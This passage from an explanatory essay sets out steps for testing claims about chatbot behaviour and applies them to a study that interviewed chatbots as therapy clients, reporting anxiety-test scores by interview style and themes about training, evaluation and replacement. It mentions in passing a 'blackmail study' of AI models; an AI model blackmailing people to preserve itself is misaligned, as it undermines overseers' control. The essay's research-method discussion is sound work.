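2. Send the same prompt again in at least 20 fresh conversations and count how often the behaviour returns.
3. Reword the prompt in several ways that keep its meaning, and count again.
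4. Write a control prompt that removes the supposed cause and changes as little else as possible.
5. State a rival explanation from the training data by asking what kinds of text would make this output likely.
6. Find new prompts for which the two explanations predict different results, and write down the predictions before running them.

The second step can also include resampling from partway through the model's reasoning, as in the blackmail study, if the model shows its reasoning and the software allows it.

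In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025, revised July 2026), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues told chatbots that they were therapy clients and asked about their early years, failures and fears. Gemini compared its pre-training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and called a later stage of training its "Strict Parents". Grok and ChatGPT also described inner conflict, while Claude declined to play the client. Someone who read only one of these transcripts might conclude that training had left the model anxious.

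The first step matters because the researchers used consumer apps, which companies can update at any time. They recorded which version they used and published data from 525 sessions, 25 in each condition.

The stories recurred when the researchers repeated the interviews. Coders who didn't know which condition each answer came from checked the answers for 11 themes, including training, shame, evaluation and being replaceable. To test whether the themes built up as each chatbot elaborated on its earlier answers, the researchers also asked every question in a new conversation. Over a whole session, the themes were still 96% as common as in a single continuous conversation. The first answer already contained 2.3 themes on average.

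Rewording the prompt produced less stable results. In one experiment, a warmer interviewer got slightly fewer of these themes, a difference that could be chance. In another, a warm interviewer got far more than a neutral one, but the neutral prompt also asked for shorter answers, which left less room for themes. ChatGPT's score on a questionnaire about worry also depended on the format. In one mode, it got the highest possible score when it was given one question at a time, and close to the lowest when it was given them all together.

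The control prompts gave the clearest result. At the end of some interviews, the researchers gave the chatbots the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored out of 21. In people, a score of 10 or more counts as moderate or severe anxiety.

| Style of interview | Sessions with a moderate or severe score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 20 of 25 (80%) | 61% to 91% |
| Cognitive therapy | 24 of 25 (96%) | 80% to 99% |
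| Neutral | 0 of 25 | 0% to 13% |
| Declines to treat the model as having feelings | 0 of 24 | 0% to 14% |

The intervals for the first two rows are far from those for the last two, so 25 sessions were enough to show that the style of interview strongly affected the scores. The chatbots recognized the test in every session, so recognition can't explain the difference. Calling these models anxious without naming the conditions would be misleading, because the same products scored almost zero in a neutral interview.

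The intervals are still too narrow for a claim about warm conversations in general. Each style used one set of instructions, and the 25 sessions covered only five product versions, five sessions each. A different set of warm instructions might have given quite different results.

Khadangi and colleagues claim more broadly that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a pattern of themes about training, evaluation and constraint that appear in different words in different situations. They support this by noting that the themes also appeared when they replaced therapy with a performance review. They explicitly make no claim about consciousness or suffering.

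That control removed the therapist but kept questions such as "If you had a recurring fear, what would it be?" The total count of themes also includes statements about training and limitations, which may simply be accurate. When the researchers told the chatbots to describe themselves unemotionally and in the third person, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, but the total number of themes barely changed. Part of the stable pattern may therefore be that chatbots describe their training and limitations when asked about themselves.

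Another possible explanation is the training data, which contains therapy blogs, trauma memoirs, clinical questionnaires and many descriptions of how companies build chatbots. As with the ciphers, what is common in that text may influence the answer. A model playing a therapy client needs a difficult past to describe, and the best-known facts about a chatbot's past are its training, its testing and the models that replaced it. Khadangi and colleagues accept that models have this material, but argue that it doesn't explain why the same few themes keep recurring. The training data can explain much of that repetition, because a chatbot's past includes little else to describe.

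Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the therapy setting and changing the biography, for example by asking the same models to play a retired beekeeper. If the stories come from the role and the biography, the beekeeper should talk about lost hives and family quarrels. If the models have a stable pattern of their own, the beekeeper should still express fear of evaluators and a sense of worth that depends on being useful, and should do so more often than beekeepers in therapy stories written by people. Twenty characters with five conversations each would be a much better test than 100 conversations with the beekeeper. Khadangi and colleagues list giving the models other identities among the experiments still to do.
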